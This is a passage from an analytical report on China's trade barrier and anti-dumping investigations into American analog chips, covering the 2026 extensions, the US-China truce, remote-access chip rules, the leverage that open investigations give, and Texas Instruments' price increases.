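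Like a Section 301 case, a trade barrier investigation lets a government judge another country's policies without calculating a dumping margin or a subsidy rate. China and the United States could therefore each cover whole areas of the other's economic policy in one case, which would be impossible in a dispute about the price of gate drivers.

### The autumn of 2026

MOFCOM extended both trade barrier investigations by three months, to 27 December 2026, citing their complexity. AsiaOne's *China extends two trade barrier probes into US till December 27* (2026) noted that the announcement came days after new US-China trade talks. The decisions are dated 27 September, exactly six months after the cases began, so MOFCOM had to act by then. The extension let it avoid either ruling against the United States just after the talks or dropping the cases as a gesture.

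Trump and Xi held a summit that September and met again in Shenzhen in November. VOA reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The American account and the written record had differed in a similar way after Busan.

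Relations over chips were less friendly. In November the United States introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. With remote access, a Chinese company could train an AI model over the internet on chips that it cannot legally import, while the chips stay in a data centre elsewhere. AI processors had also been in dispute in the week of MOFCOM's January 2025 statement.

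The open trade barrier cases would make it easier for China to act on its threat. The supply chain investigation already covers limits on high-tech exports, and its list of practices is open-ended, so MOFCOM could add the new rule without opening a new case. A duty on analog chips would be less targeted, because it would fall on Texas Instruments and its Chinese customers, which have little to do with renting AI processors.

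Several of the truce's main terms, including the American suspension of higher tariffs and the Chinese suspension of export controls, ran for one year, to 10 November 2026. On 25 November Washington announced its findings on excess capacity and proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. With MOFCOM's extension, its own findings are due a month later, so it can take that proposal into account.

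### How an open investigation gives leverage

An investigation can put pressure on foreign companies well before any duty is imposed. In the chip case, MOFCOM could have demanded deposits from 12 November 2025, 60 days after the opening notice and 13 days after the Busan meeting. MOFCOM would probably have taken longer, since it needed eight months in the dichlorosilane case and about eleven for pecans. But a Chinese carmaker choosing a chip for a new model could not be sure of that. With an alleged dumping margin of about 300 percent, even a small chance of a duty was a reason to consider another supplier.

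The truce made it harder for companies to decide whether to answer the questionnaires. A company that trusted the White House and did not answer risked a duty based on the petitioner's figures if the case continued. Answering might have meant handing over sensitive data for a case that was about to end.

Beijing would have lost very little by giving up the case. Unlike in the 2018 sorghum case, importers had paid no deposits, so there was nothing to refund. Chinese factories that bought American chips would have been relieved. The main losers would have been the Chinese chipmakers that had hoped for protection, and they were not part of the negotiations.

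Such a case requires little of China, which also limits its value in a negotiation. American officials could see that China had not yet imposed anything and that a duty would hurt Chinese buyers. The chip investigations were one of about a dozen items on the White House's list of Chinese commitments, alongside rare earths and soybeans, so it is impossible to say what, if anything, Washington gave in return for that item. Rare earth controls surely gave China more leverage, since they could stop factories outside China.

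A dumping case also loses force with time because it has a fixed deadline, which the January 2025 statement did not. MOFCOM never opened a subsidy case, so it never had to close one, and it can still invite chipmakers to file. The subsidy threat therefore takes the least effort to maintain, and it is probably the easiest for American companies to ignore.

### Evidence of an industrial purpose

The dumping case had commercial as well as diplomatic motives. Chinese chipmakers had been complaining about Texas Instruments since 2023, and their association filed its petition more than seven weeks before the Madrid talks. The case covered two product types that Chinese companies already made. Beijing could have targeted a much larger share of American chip exports if it had wanted only to alarm Washington.

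Investors and analysts also took the industrial effect seriously. According to 陳's summary, Bernstein saw the case as a sign of rising US-China tension but also thought it would speed up the replacement of American analog chips with Chinese ones. Some of that effect could last even if MOFCOM dropped the case, because a manufacturer that has tested and approved a Chinese chip as a precaution has less reason to return to an American one.

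The parties probably had different aims. The association wanted higher prices and more customers for its members, while MOFCOM chose to open the case the day before the Madrid talks. Diplomacy then seems to have decided the outcome, since Chinese pecan growers got a preliminary finding and deposits during the truce, while the chipmakers, in a far more important industry, apparently got neither.

Another possible reason for the delay is that the complaint became less urgent as American prices rose. Huanqiu reports that Texas Instruments raised prices on more than 3,300 products in June 2025, by over 10 percent on average, and on more than 60,000 products that August. It says the company raised prices again in April 2026, by 15 to 85 percent, two months after Analog Devices raised its prices by about 15 percent.

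The 2025 price increases are hard to reconcile with Texas Instruments' statement to analysts that October that prices for the same products were falling slightly. Perhaps the increases applied to list prices that its largest customers did not pay. The 2026 increases are much less doubtful and would have given MOFCOM a good commercial reason to let the case lapse that September, but they cannot explain why the White House announced the end of the case ten months earlier.

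Rising prices would also make the case harder to revive, because a new petition would need recent evidence and MOFCOM would probably examine prices from 2025 or 2026 instead of 2024.
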